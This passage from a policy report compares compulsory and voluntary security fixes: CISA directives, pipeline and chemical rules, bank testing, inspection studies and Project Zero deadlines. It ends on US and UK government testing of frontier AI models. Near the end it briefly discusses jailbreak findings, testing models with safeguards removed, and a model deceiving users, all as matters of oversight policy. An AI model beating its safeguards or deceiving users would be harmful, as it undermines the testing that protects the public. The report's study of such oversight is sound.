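Part of the delay was outside the agencies' control. More than 50 of them used email suppliers that did not let them switch off an outdated form of encryption, which the order required. DHS granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline. The General Services Administration, which negotiates many of the government's technology contracts, told GAO that CISA had not consulted it about suppliers before issuing the order. Officials at NIST said that CISA often contacted them only a week or two before issuing a directive and did not always use their technical comments. Drafting the order quickly probably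 made it harder to obey.

### Agencies compared with everyone else

In November 2021 CISA ordered agencies to fix any flaw on a new list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Under CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a flaw qualifies only if a remedy exists and there is reliable evidence that attackers are using the flaw. Deadlines vary, but most flaws added since spring 2022 have had a three-week deadline, according to *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), a study for the security ratings company Bitsight.

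Anyone can read the list, but only federal agencies have to act on it. Comparing agencies with other organisations is therefore an unusually useful way to judge the effect of making fixes compulsory.

*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley) compares agencies to the state and local governments and infrastructure owners that subscribe to CISA's free scanning. The share of listed flaws that stayed exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent among agencies and by 31 per cent among subscribers. The subscribers were under no order to fix the flaws, so the order probably doesn't account for all of the agencies' improvement.

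The gap between 72 and 31 per cent is hard to interpret because CISA's account does not give the starting points. If 50 per cent of agencies' listed flaws and 20 per cent of subscribers' had been exposed that long at first, both groups would have ended at about 14 per cent, and the order would have brought agencies up to the standard of organisations that volunteered for scanning. If both had started at 50 per cent, agencies would have ended at 14 per cent and subscribers at about 35, which would be a much stronger case for compulsion.

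CISA has also published figures for agencies alone, which fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in the catalogue's first two years or so. This total is a poor measure of risk because it depends on how many computers the government owns. The Record reports that agencies' exposure through listed flaws on internet-facing systems fell by 79 per cent between fiscal years 2022 and 2023, even though the list grew. A longer list should have raised exposure, so the change in its length doesn't explain the fall, though there is no comparison group.

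Edwards's study avoids some of these problems because Bitsight scans the whole internet and does not depend on CISA or the agencies. It covered more than a million organisations, but only about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, because many can't be seen from outside. Federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the flaws by the deadline than other organisations did, an average difference of about 15 percentage points.

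| Measure | Under orders | Not under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in share of listed flaws exposed 45 days or more (Goldstein and colleagues) | 72% | 31% |
| Critical flaws with a one-week deadline, fixed in time (Edwards) | 53.6% | 34.2% |

Some of the 15 points may reflect the size of federal agencies rather than the order. Edwards also found that larger organisations fix listed flaws faster, and he compared federal agencies, many of which are large, with organisations of every size. But governments as a whole were among the slowest sectors in his data. He attributes this to state and local governments, which the orders do not bind. That makes it less likely that federal agencies would have fixed flaws quickly anyway. The order probably helped, though by less than 15 points if size matters much. Agencies still missed the deadline for nearly half of the most urgent flaws.

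The list seems to have done little about weaknesses that owners had already ignored for years. It includes Heartbleed, the flaw that university researchers warned operators about in 2014. Across all the organisations in Edwards's data, owners fixed Heartbleed by CISA's deadline in 0.44 per cent of cases. Most of these owners had no duty to act, and those willing to patch voluntarily had presumably done so long before.

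### Three days to patch

ExecutiveGov reports that on 10 June 2026 CISA issued a directive replacing its 2019 and 2021 orders. The deadline for fixing each flaw now depends on whether the affected system is open to the internet, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of flaws known to be exploited, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and how much control the attacker would gain. If a flaw meets all four criteria, agencies have three days to fix it and must also check whether anyone has already broken in.

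The directive allows agencies to postpone less dangerous repairs. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1 per cent of flaws needed fixing within three days, and 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. This could solve the problem of lists that mark nearly everything as urgent. Agencies must also confirm every three months which of their internet addresses are exposed, so that CISA's scanners do not miss unreported systems (CISA, 2026).

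CISA shortened the deadlines partly because AI is helping attackers exploit new flaws sooner. Organisations in general are also getting slower at fixing flaws. CISA officials cited a report by the telecommunications company Verizon, which found that organisations fully fixed 26 per cent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list at CISA, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can manage three-day repairs, and expects such deadlines to be frequent. An early test came on 26 October, when CISA listed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and gave agencies until the 29th to fix them. PHP is built into many other products, so agencies first had to find every copy and sometimes work with contractors to update it, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. The security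 company CrowdStrike had seen attackers probing the flaws but no successful attacks. If many three-day orders concern flaws that attackers can't yet use reliably, agencies may start taking the orders less seriously.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the directive's timelines, so there is no full record yet. The share of flaws fixed on time will probably fall at first, even if agencies repair them faster than before, because a repair that would have met the old three-week deadline can miss the new three-day one. Median repair time would be a fairer measure of progress.

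### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

TSA moved from advice to orders after a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down its fuel deliveries in May 2021. Later that month TSA ordered the operators of critical pipelines to report cyber incidents, name a security coordinator and compare their practices with its guidelines. A second directive in July required specific protective measures.

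TSA could move this quickly because the law lets it issue urgent security directives without public notice or comment and without the usual comparison of costs and benefits, a power it also cites in its later pipeline directives. But the speed led many operators to ask for workarounds or more time, because their control systems are often harder to change than office computers. Politico reported in May 2022 that the requests had overwhelmed TSA's cybersecurity team, according to SecurityWeek. When a large share of owners need exceptions to a rule, repairs are delayed and staff spend time on requests that they would otherwise spend checking repairs.

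In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive with advice from the industry. It now sets outcomes, such as separating control systems from other networks, and lets each operator choose how to reach them. TSA (2022) called this approach "performance-based", and a Federal Register notice calls it the most significant change TSA made as it renewed the directives. The rewrite may not have weakened the rule much, even though the industry disliked the original and advised on the change. TSA could not process the exceptions that the original rule generated, so that rule was probably less strict in practice than it looked.

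Flexible rules are harder to check, however. If a rule requires an operator to change its passwords every 90 days, an inspector can quickly confirm that it has. Deciding whether an unusual network design keeps an intruder away from the pumps takes expertise, which TSA's pipeline branch was short of in 2021.

TSA's mandatory directives fixed one clear problem with the voluntary reviews, which had let operators decide which of their own facilities were critical. Under the directives, TSA decides which operators are critical, notifies them and sets deadlines.

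There is much less public evidence about what the operators have repaired. They must send TSA a plan each year for assessing their own security measures, and keep records that TSA can inspect, but TSA treats security details of this kind as sensitive. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* gives TSA's estimate that about 100 operators will spend 80,231 hours a year on this paperwork. That is some 800 hours each, or about two days a week of one person's time, which is not much for a company running a major pipeline. The estimate doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. TSA could publish the share of operators whose measures passed inspection without naming any of them.

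The directives were meant to be temporary, so TSA has had to keep renewing them. It said in 2022 that it would begin work on a permanent rule, and published a proposal in November 2024. Early in 2026 it was still collecting plans under the directives and asked for approval to continue for three more years, so it does not seem to have expected a permanent rule soon. An operator deciding whether to pay for a new network has to guess whether the requirement will still exist when the work is finished. TSA's repeated renewals have probably made it sensible so far to assume that it will.

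### Chemical plants without a rule

Chemical plants are a test of what happens when a compulsory programme ends. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants holding dangerous chemicals to report them to DHS. Plants that DHS judged to be at high risk had to write a security plan, carry it out and accept inspections. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. According to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)*, the agency can no longer require plants to report their chemicals or follow their security plans, and can't inspect them for compliance.

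Few people in Congress opposed the programme. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension just before the Senate left for its summer break, as Axios (2023) reported. The industry wanted the programme back, and 3E, a company that advises on chemical regulation, lists the main trade groups for chemical makers and distributors among its supporters. This support makes sense because a firm that already spends money on security loses nothing when the law makes its competitors do the same. Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023) describes how the government also stopped checking plant workers' names against terrorist watch lists, which companies can't do for themselves.

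CISA officials said after the lapse that more than a third of past inspections had found at least one security gap. The inspected plants had a legal duty to follow their plans and expected inspectors to visit, so voluntary assessments should find gaps at least as often. The figure does not show how serious the gaps were or how quickly plants closed them.

When the rule lapsed in July 2023, CISA lost its power to collect evidence as well as its power to order repairs. This prevents the before-and-after comparison of plants that would ideally show what the rule contributed. Nobody can count the gaps in plants that inspectors no longer visit, and CISA no longer receives the compulsory reports that showed which plants held dangerous chemicals. In September 2023, the Congressional Research Service (2023) could analyse only potential effects on the industry's security. Jen Easterly, then CISA's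 director, said the risk grew every day without renewal, which is a plausible judgement but not a measurement.

The remaining programme, CISA's ChemLock, is voluntary. It launched in 2021 and offers plants free advice, visits and help with security plans. After four months without the rule, Murray noted in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no compulsory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years. ChemLock's results could not fill the gap in the evidence, because plants that volunteer are unlikely to be typical. CISA could learn more by asking a random sample of formerly regulated plants to accept a visit and publishing how many agreed, though it could not require plants to take part.

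Some plants have probably kept most of what they built, since fences stay up after a law expires and insurers or a parent company may still expect them. Security guards, training and background checks cost money every year, so they would probably be cut first. After the lapse, supporters in Congress tried again to restore the programme, including through an amendment to the annual defence bill from Representative Laurel Lee of Florida. CISA has since archived the programme's web page, which still lists the authority as expired.

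### Banks and supervised attacks

Bank supervisors take an approach between giving advice and setting a fixed deadline. In Britain, the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, covers the firms that matter most to the financial system. Hired testers study which attackers are likely to target a firm, then use those attackers' methods against its live systems, with only a few staff told in advance. The firm then writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and its supervisors track the firm's progress.

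The plan can give a bank a year to redesign its network and a day to fix a password, whereas a single 30-day limit would apply to both. It also depends on supervisors who know the bank and will keep dealing with it. A bank can't end that relationship the way a power company can stop inviting CISA, and its supervisor has many other ways to put pressure on it.

The Bank publishes summaries of what the tests find, without naming firms. The same weaknesses keep appearing, including badly protected passwords, accounts with more access than they need, unpatched or poorly configured systems, and monitoring that fails to detect the testers. Several of these match what CISA found at the unnamed infrastructure operator in 2025. Because the tests cover different firms from one year to the next, weaknesses could recur even if each bank fixes its problems after its own test. They could also recur because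 banks repair the particular password the testers found but leave the habit that produced it. The summaries don't follow individual firms from one test to the next, so they can't be used to distinguish between these explanations or to conclude that compulsory plans don't work.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration testing on live systems at least every three years. Each firm then gives the authorities a summary of the findings and its remediation plan, and receives a certificate that other EU countries can recognise.

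The certificate confirms that the firm carried out the test properly, not that it fixed anything. A bank could therefore hold a valid certificate while serious weaknesses stayed open, which would mislead a customer or foreign regulator who took it as proof of good security. However, the three-year cycle gives the authorities a chance to check the repairs. Testers returning to the same bank could begin with the routes that worked last time, and the authorities could publish how many were still open.

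## What studies of inspections and disclosure deadlines show

A binding directive combines scans, a deadline and reports to the White House, so researchers can't tell from the federal record which of these matters most. They have come closer to separating their effects in two other fields. In workplace safety, regulators inspect so many firms that researchers can compare inspected firms with uninspected ones, and fined firms with unfined ones. In software, some researchers publish the flaws they find after a set time, which puts pressure on companies without any law.

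### Inspections by lottery

Safety inspectors often visit a firm because it has just had an accident. Injuries tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so a before-and-after comparison makes inspections look more effective than they are. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, also inspected randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

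Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, converted from the logarithms in the paper, are reductions of about 2 to 16 per cent for injuries and about 8 to 40 per cent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales or the firms' survival.

The researchers had no list of the firms that the lottery had passed over, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves, matching on industry, region and size. Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, was therefore a little generous in comparing the study to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate for the same reason, though it accepted that injury trends in the two groups had been similar before the inspections.

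Levine also estimated that an inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Only about $33,000 of that comes from lower compensation costs. The rest depends on what executives told an insurer about indirect costs such as lost production, and the estimate leaves out what firms spent on safety improvements. Still, if it is roughly right, many firms had overlooked improvements that would have paid for themselves, and an inspection prompted them to act. A security assessment can sometimes do the same.

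A much larger federal study used a true lottery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the national regulator, randomly chose which of the most hazardous workplaces to inspect, and researchers followed 13,251 of them. According to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy that supported the study, inspected workplaces had 4 per cent fewer serious injuries over four years, or 0.8 fewer per inspection. If inspections did nothing, a difference this large would still appear by chance about 7 times in 100, so Arnold Ventures called the result highly suggestive but not strong evidence.

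Within the next three years, OSHA also inspected 24 per cent of the workplaces that lost the lottery, so the measured effect is too small. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or between $1,400 and $4,250 per injury avoided, depending on the estimate.

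The newest review of the whole field, *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026), reports a bigger effect. It pooled studies from Europe and North America and found a 25 per cent lower risk of injury at inspected workplaces, with a confidence interval from 3 to 43 per cent. I would trust the lottery studies more, because most studies in this field did not assign inspections at random, according to the survey *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*. The gap between the results is also a reason to be cautious about security figures that have no comparison group.

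Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect. Inspecting those where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. DHS's goal for visiting high-priority sites, which it missed, was based on a similar idea.

### The effect of a fine

Workplace inspections seem to prevent far more injuries when they end in a penalty. Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, studied manufacturers in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties cut injuries by 19 to 24 per cent a year for two years, while inspections without penalties had no detectable effect. They also found no effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

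Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, found that an OSHA inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 19 per cent in 1979–85, 11 per cent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 per cent in 1992–98. They could not fully explain the decline.

In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) examined 43 studies of nine kinds of policy. They found strong evidence that three kinds are effective, including inspections with penalties, and weaker evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect.

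But these studies cannot show that the fines themselves caused the improvements. Inspectors fine firms where they find violations, and a firm with no violations has less to improve, so the comparison mixes the effect of being fined with the effect of having something to fix. To separate the two, a regulator would have to find the same violations at two groups of firms and fine only one group, chosen at random, which none of these studies did.

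Some evidence suggests that penalties lead to safety improvements beyond the violations they punish. *What kinds of injuries do OSHA inspections prevent?* (Haviland et al., 2010) found that inspections with penalties also reduced injuries unrelated to the safety standards. Managers may re-examine the whole workplace after paying a fine. A power company that repaired only the listed findings would benefit less from an assessment than one that also looked for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

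### Visits that employers ask for

In workplace safety, the closest match to DHS's voluntary visits is a consultation, in which an employer invites the regulator to look for hazards. In Washington State, consultations can't lead to a citation, a formal notice of a violation that may carry a fine. However, the employer must correct any violations found, according to the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Injury Claims after Inspection* (2018).

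Foley (2025), in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*, used workers' compensation claims to compare the state's inspections and consultations. The table shows five-year average changes in the year after a visit at fixed workplaces such as factories. The right-hand column leaves out strains and similar injuries because the state has no specific rule on the hazards that cause them.

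| Contact with the regulator | All injury claims | Claims without strains and similar injuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2% | +1.0% |
| Inspection, no citation | −15.5% | −10.4% |
| Inspection with citation | −24.7% | −26.5% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | −10.7% |

Consultations reduced total injuries nearly as much as inspections that ended in a citation. Where the rules are specific, consultations did less than half as well as those inspections, and about as well as inspections that led to no citation. Advice may work best on problems the law does not cover, and enforcement on those it does. The difference could also be noise, because only 101 consultations met the study's conditions in the latest year, compared with 427 inspected firms.

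The results were worse at workplaces that move around, such as building sites. Claims there rose by an average of 13.8 per cent after consultations, compared with a fall of 3.1 per cent at firms the regulator did not visit. Foley found that this result varied widely from year to year and could not explain it.

Employers who ask for a consultation may also have already decided to improve safety. Foley adjusted for each firm's size and past claims but could not adjust for the manager's intentions. In his testimony, Levine described an extreme version of this problem in OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, a recognition scheme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average. A firm must have a below-average rate to join and to stay. If 100 average firms tried the scheme's methods and the methods did nothing, some would still qualify because they had fewer injuries that year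 by chance, and the members would look safer than other firms.

*Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave* (Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues, 2024) describes a Norwegian trial that, unusually, assigned both enforcement and advice at random. It divided 96 municipalities' home-care services into three groups. The first was inspected and given a list of changes to make to avoid sanctions. The second sent managers and staff representatives to workshops with inspectors, and the third received nothing. Neither the inspections nor the workshops had a statistically significant effect on employees' health or sick leave. But only 42 per cent of employees answered the first questionnaire, 65 per cent of those later dropped out, and the pandemic began during the follow-up. Back pain and stress may also take longer than accidents to decrease after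 managers make changes.

DHS worried that asking owners too many questions would drive them away. Yet Washington carried out an average of 1,748 consultations a year between 2020 and 2023, although employers knew they would have to correct what the consultants found. More employers might have volunteered under a looser rule, but the requirement did not drive them all away.

### Ninety days to publication

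Regulators cannot visit every workplace, so Tompa has suggested publishing information about employers who break the rules, according to IWH, the Canadian research institute where he works. Software researchers have used publicity this way for years. They report a flaw privately to the company that makes the product (the vendor) and set a date on which they will publish the details whether or not a fix exists. Publication embarrasses the vendor and alerts its customers, but also tells attackers about the flaw.

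The best evidence on how vendors respond to disclosure comes from *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), which found that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. For example, a vendor with a 1 per cent chance each day of patching a secret flaw would patch about 60 per cent of such flaws within 90 days. At 2.5 per cent a day, it would patch about 90 per cent. Disclosure was not random, so flaws that became public may have differed in other ways from those that stayed secret.

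Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used products, sets the best-known disclosure deadline. Its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, explains the rule (Google Project Zero, 2019). A vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 14 more if it promises a fix within that extra time. If it ships the fix in time, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users can install it. The team had extended a deadline beyond these rules in only 10 of 2,103 cases.

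Before this, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. The results below cover February 2015, when the 14-day extension became available, to July 2025.

| Outcome | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day extension | 238 | 12.4% |
| Published without a fix | 60 | 3.1% |
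| Total | 1,927 | 100% |

Vendors had not fixed 298 flaws by day 90, but they fixed 80 per cent of those during the 14-day extension. They would be unlikely to fix so many in two weeks at their own pace, so the deadline probably sped up their work. In early results, Google (2015) reported that vendors had met the 90-day deadline for 85 per cent of the first 154 flaws they fixed.

These rates are far higher than those for DHS's surveys or CISA's warnings, but several factors inflate them. They exclude reports that the vendor rejected. Project Zero mostly tests products from companies with paid security engineers, and its researchers often suggest a patch. The team also acknowledges that some vendors give its reports priority over reports without deadlines. Part of the improvement may therefore come from vendors delaying work on other people's reports, and that part would shrink if every report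 had a deadline.

Open-source maintainers often have no such engineers. By November they had apparently patched fewer than half of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May, even though Anthropic has a similar 90-day rule. Deadlines can lead companies to prioritize repairs, but they don't give unpaid volunteers more time to make them.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also published a notice within about a week of each report, before any fix exists. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, said each notice would name the vendor, the product, the report date and the 90-day deadline, but not the flaw. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists these notices publicly. By 3 November 2026, 46 of that year's reports had passed their 90th day. Vendors had closed 37 of them in time and three more within the next two weeks, and six were still open. Five of those six concern Google's own Android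 and Pixel products. Google had received three of the Pixel reports in March, so they were more than four months overdue. Google evidently tolerated the publicity for months, even though it employs the researchers.

Disclosing a flaw before a fix exists can also help attackers. An analysis of 473 exploited flaws, described in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, found that publishing working attack code before a patch gave criminals a head start and did not make companies fix flaws faster. This doesn't directly contradict Arora and colleagues, because attack code is more dangerous than a description of a flaw, and the sample includes only flaws that attackers used. Project Zero responds to the general worry about helping attackers by arguing that its reports usually cover one step of a longer attack, and that anyone able to build the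 rest could find another flaw. That argument is weaker now that AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner.

### How far the results carry over

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure how inspections affect them, but serious breaches are rare. The published federal study found that inspections cut injuries by 9 per cent. If they cut the risk of a serious breach by the same proportion, and 5 per cent of uninspected plants suffered one each year, researchers would need about 35,000 inspected plants and as many uninspected ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. Repairs are much easier to study, because fewer than 400 findings in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the repair rate from 50 to 60 per cent, if the findings were independent of one another.

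Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so an experiment that randomized developers would show almost nothing. But a testing institute could randomly set deadlines for some findings and not others, then retest them all. The developer might prioritize the findings with deadlines, as some software vendors do, so the institute would have to check whether repairs to the others slowed down.

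Incident counts can also mislead as injury records do. Levine avoided employers' injury logs because inspectors often find them incomplete and require better ones. After OSHA fined a few large manufacturing plants for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large plants more than doubled. A CISA assessment that leads an operator to keep better logs could likewise make intrusions appear to increase.

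Employers pay for injuries through insurance and lost production, so an inspection can prompt them to make repairs in their own interest. Inspections without consequences should prompt fewer repairs in security, where other people may bear most of the loss.

Disclosure deadlines fit AI less well than ordinary software, because a deadline needs a definite event that counts as meeting it, and blocking one jailbreak rarely stops the others. A tester could agree to treat the deadline as met when a retest of the same length finds no way through, although that would measure how hard the safeguard is to beat, not whether it is complete. Publishing the details would also be riskier, because a universal jailbreak may be ready for anyone to copy, whereas a typical Project Zero report needs substantial further work before it can be used in an attack. If people have already downloaded a model's weights,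 the developer has no reliable fix that a deadline could speed up.

Project Zero's scoreboard avoids most of these difficulties because it shows that a report exists and whether it is overdue without describing the flaw. CAISI or UK AISI could publish the same facts about each serious finding. However, the institutes depend on developers for unreleased models and for versions with safeguards removed, and a developer that objected to the scoreboard could stop providing them. Project Zero can test any product it can buy or download, so vendors can't avoid its deadline by withholding access. The institutes can likewise test released models as ordinary customers, so a public deadline is much easier to impose on findings from those models.

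## What AI developers have agreed to, and whether they kept to it

CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with five developers. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI had by then renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

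Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and do research with the developers. Developers often supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other agencies can participate, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

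The announcement is much vaguer about what happens next. It mentions "voluntary product improvements" but no deadline for giving findings to the developer, no follow-up, no retest and no commitment to publish results. The agreements themselves may include more. The 40 or more evaluations average about two a month since the first agreements, and some involved models that developers had still not released. But CAISI didn't say how many models it could have tested but didn't, so the share it tested can't be calculated.

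Testing a model with its safeguards removed measures what the underlying model can do, such as breaking into a network. An engineer can't patch a capability the way they can patch a server, but the developer can strengthen the safeguards, limit who gets the model or delay the launch. Testing with the safeguards on can reveal jailbreaks, which are closer to the findings in an infrastructure report. Anyone checking whether a developer acted on CAISI's results would first need to know which kind of test produced them.

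### The order of June 2026

O'Brien reports in *Trump signs executive order* (Associated Press) that President Trump signed his order on 2 June, less than two weeks after he postponed a ceremony because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a scheme for testing the most capable models. It lays out four steps.

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.
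2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The government's access is subject to rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

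A further clause bars anyone from reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or pre-approval of AI models.

The order doesn't require developers to fix anything. It uses the word "remediation" once, in the instructions for the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle, where it refers to flaws in ordinary software. Agencies have no firm duty to report what they find either, since they share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order covers the first two of the six steps from consent to a checked fix, and the other four depend on goodwill.

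It also covers only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its users, would not be covered unless it was also good at cyber attacks. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks in general.

The 30 days are a maximum with no minimum, so a developer could offer two days and still be taking part. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be weeks before the public does. So although O'Brien describes the vetting as happening up to a month before public release, the order may leave developers longer than that to make repairs. The extra time matters if testers need most of the 30 days to find anything, because a developer can adjust a filter in a day or two but would probably need more than the days left to retrain a model.

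The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Still, this is an improvement on TSA's old pipeline reviews, in which operators decided which of their own facilities were critical. Developers can stay out of the scheme, but those that ask for a ruling can't set the standard themselves.

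### Seven unpublished pages

The agencies apparently met their deadline. A White House official said the framework was complete by 1 August (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that officials then told a handful of technology companies at a private briefing that the government would not publish the framework, though officials were also planning a public event to promote it.

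The order made the benchmark and the threshold secret but did not classify the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out. A White House spokesperson said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four federal bodies on 1 September, according to Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. It refused despite an agreement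 the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes that list. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government was therefore clearing partners five weeks before it finished the framework, and the scheme was in use by autumn. Its reasons for secrecy included national security and the confidentiality of the customer lists from which it had drawn the partners.

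The list includes no records of test results or repairs. Such records could exist without being listed, because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the trusted partners and the legal authority for the two schemes.

OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model for testing, and companies don't have to publish the results or disclose that they took part, according to CBS News (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented jointly on a draft. The White House accepted their request to keep running A/B tests (comparisons of two versions of a model) during development without government interference. The framework reportedly applies only to proprietary models.

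A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for the text to be published, and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026), Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian think tank, argues that testing exists to reassure people and that a test can't reassure anyone if its criteria and results are secret. In a longer version, reposted by Homeland Security News Wire as *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he accepts that some details should stay classified but thinks the government could publish the rest.

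Londoño's objection is strongest for the details that would be safest to publish. An attacker might learn something from the benchmark, but almost nothing from how soon developers should respond to a finding. Semafor describes a more practical problem with secrecy, which is that companies may not volunteer for a framework they haven't seen.

He also asks whether a company that got government approval despite making a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage. If courts treated a government test as proof of reasonable care, developers would risk less by leaving a weakness unfixed.

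### How voluntary is it?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The order rules out formal licensing, but the government has other ways to press developers. In July it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier in the year it had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg story in Business Standard.

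A developer in that position may find it unwise to refuse a voluntary test. In the economic models of pollution agreements, firms cooperate when they expect something worse if they don't, so this pressure could make the scheme more effective than its text suggests. Whether it leads to repairs depends on what the government demands. The known interventions were about who could use a model, and a developer could meet those demands without fixing any weaknesses.

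### Britain loses some of its access

UK AISI also relies on agreements with developers. The institute's list of posts includes a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a collaboration with Microsoft in May 2026 that covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It describes its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as voluntary.

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official said that the companies were American and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI,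 Anthropic’s new AI models*.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Reports suggested that the institute would not get those models either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

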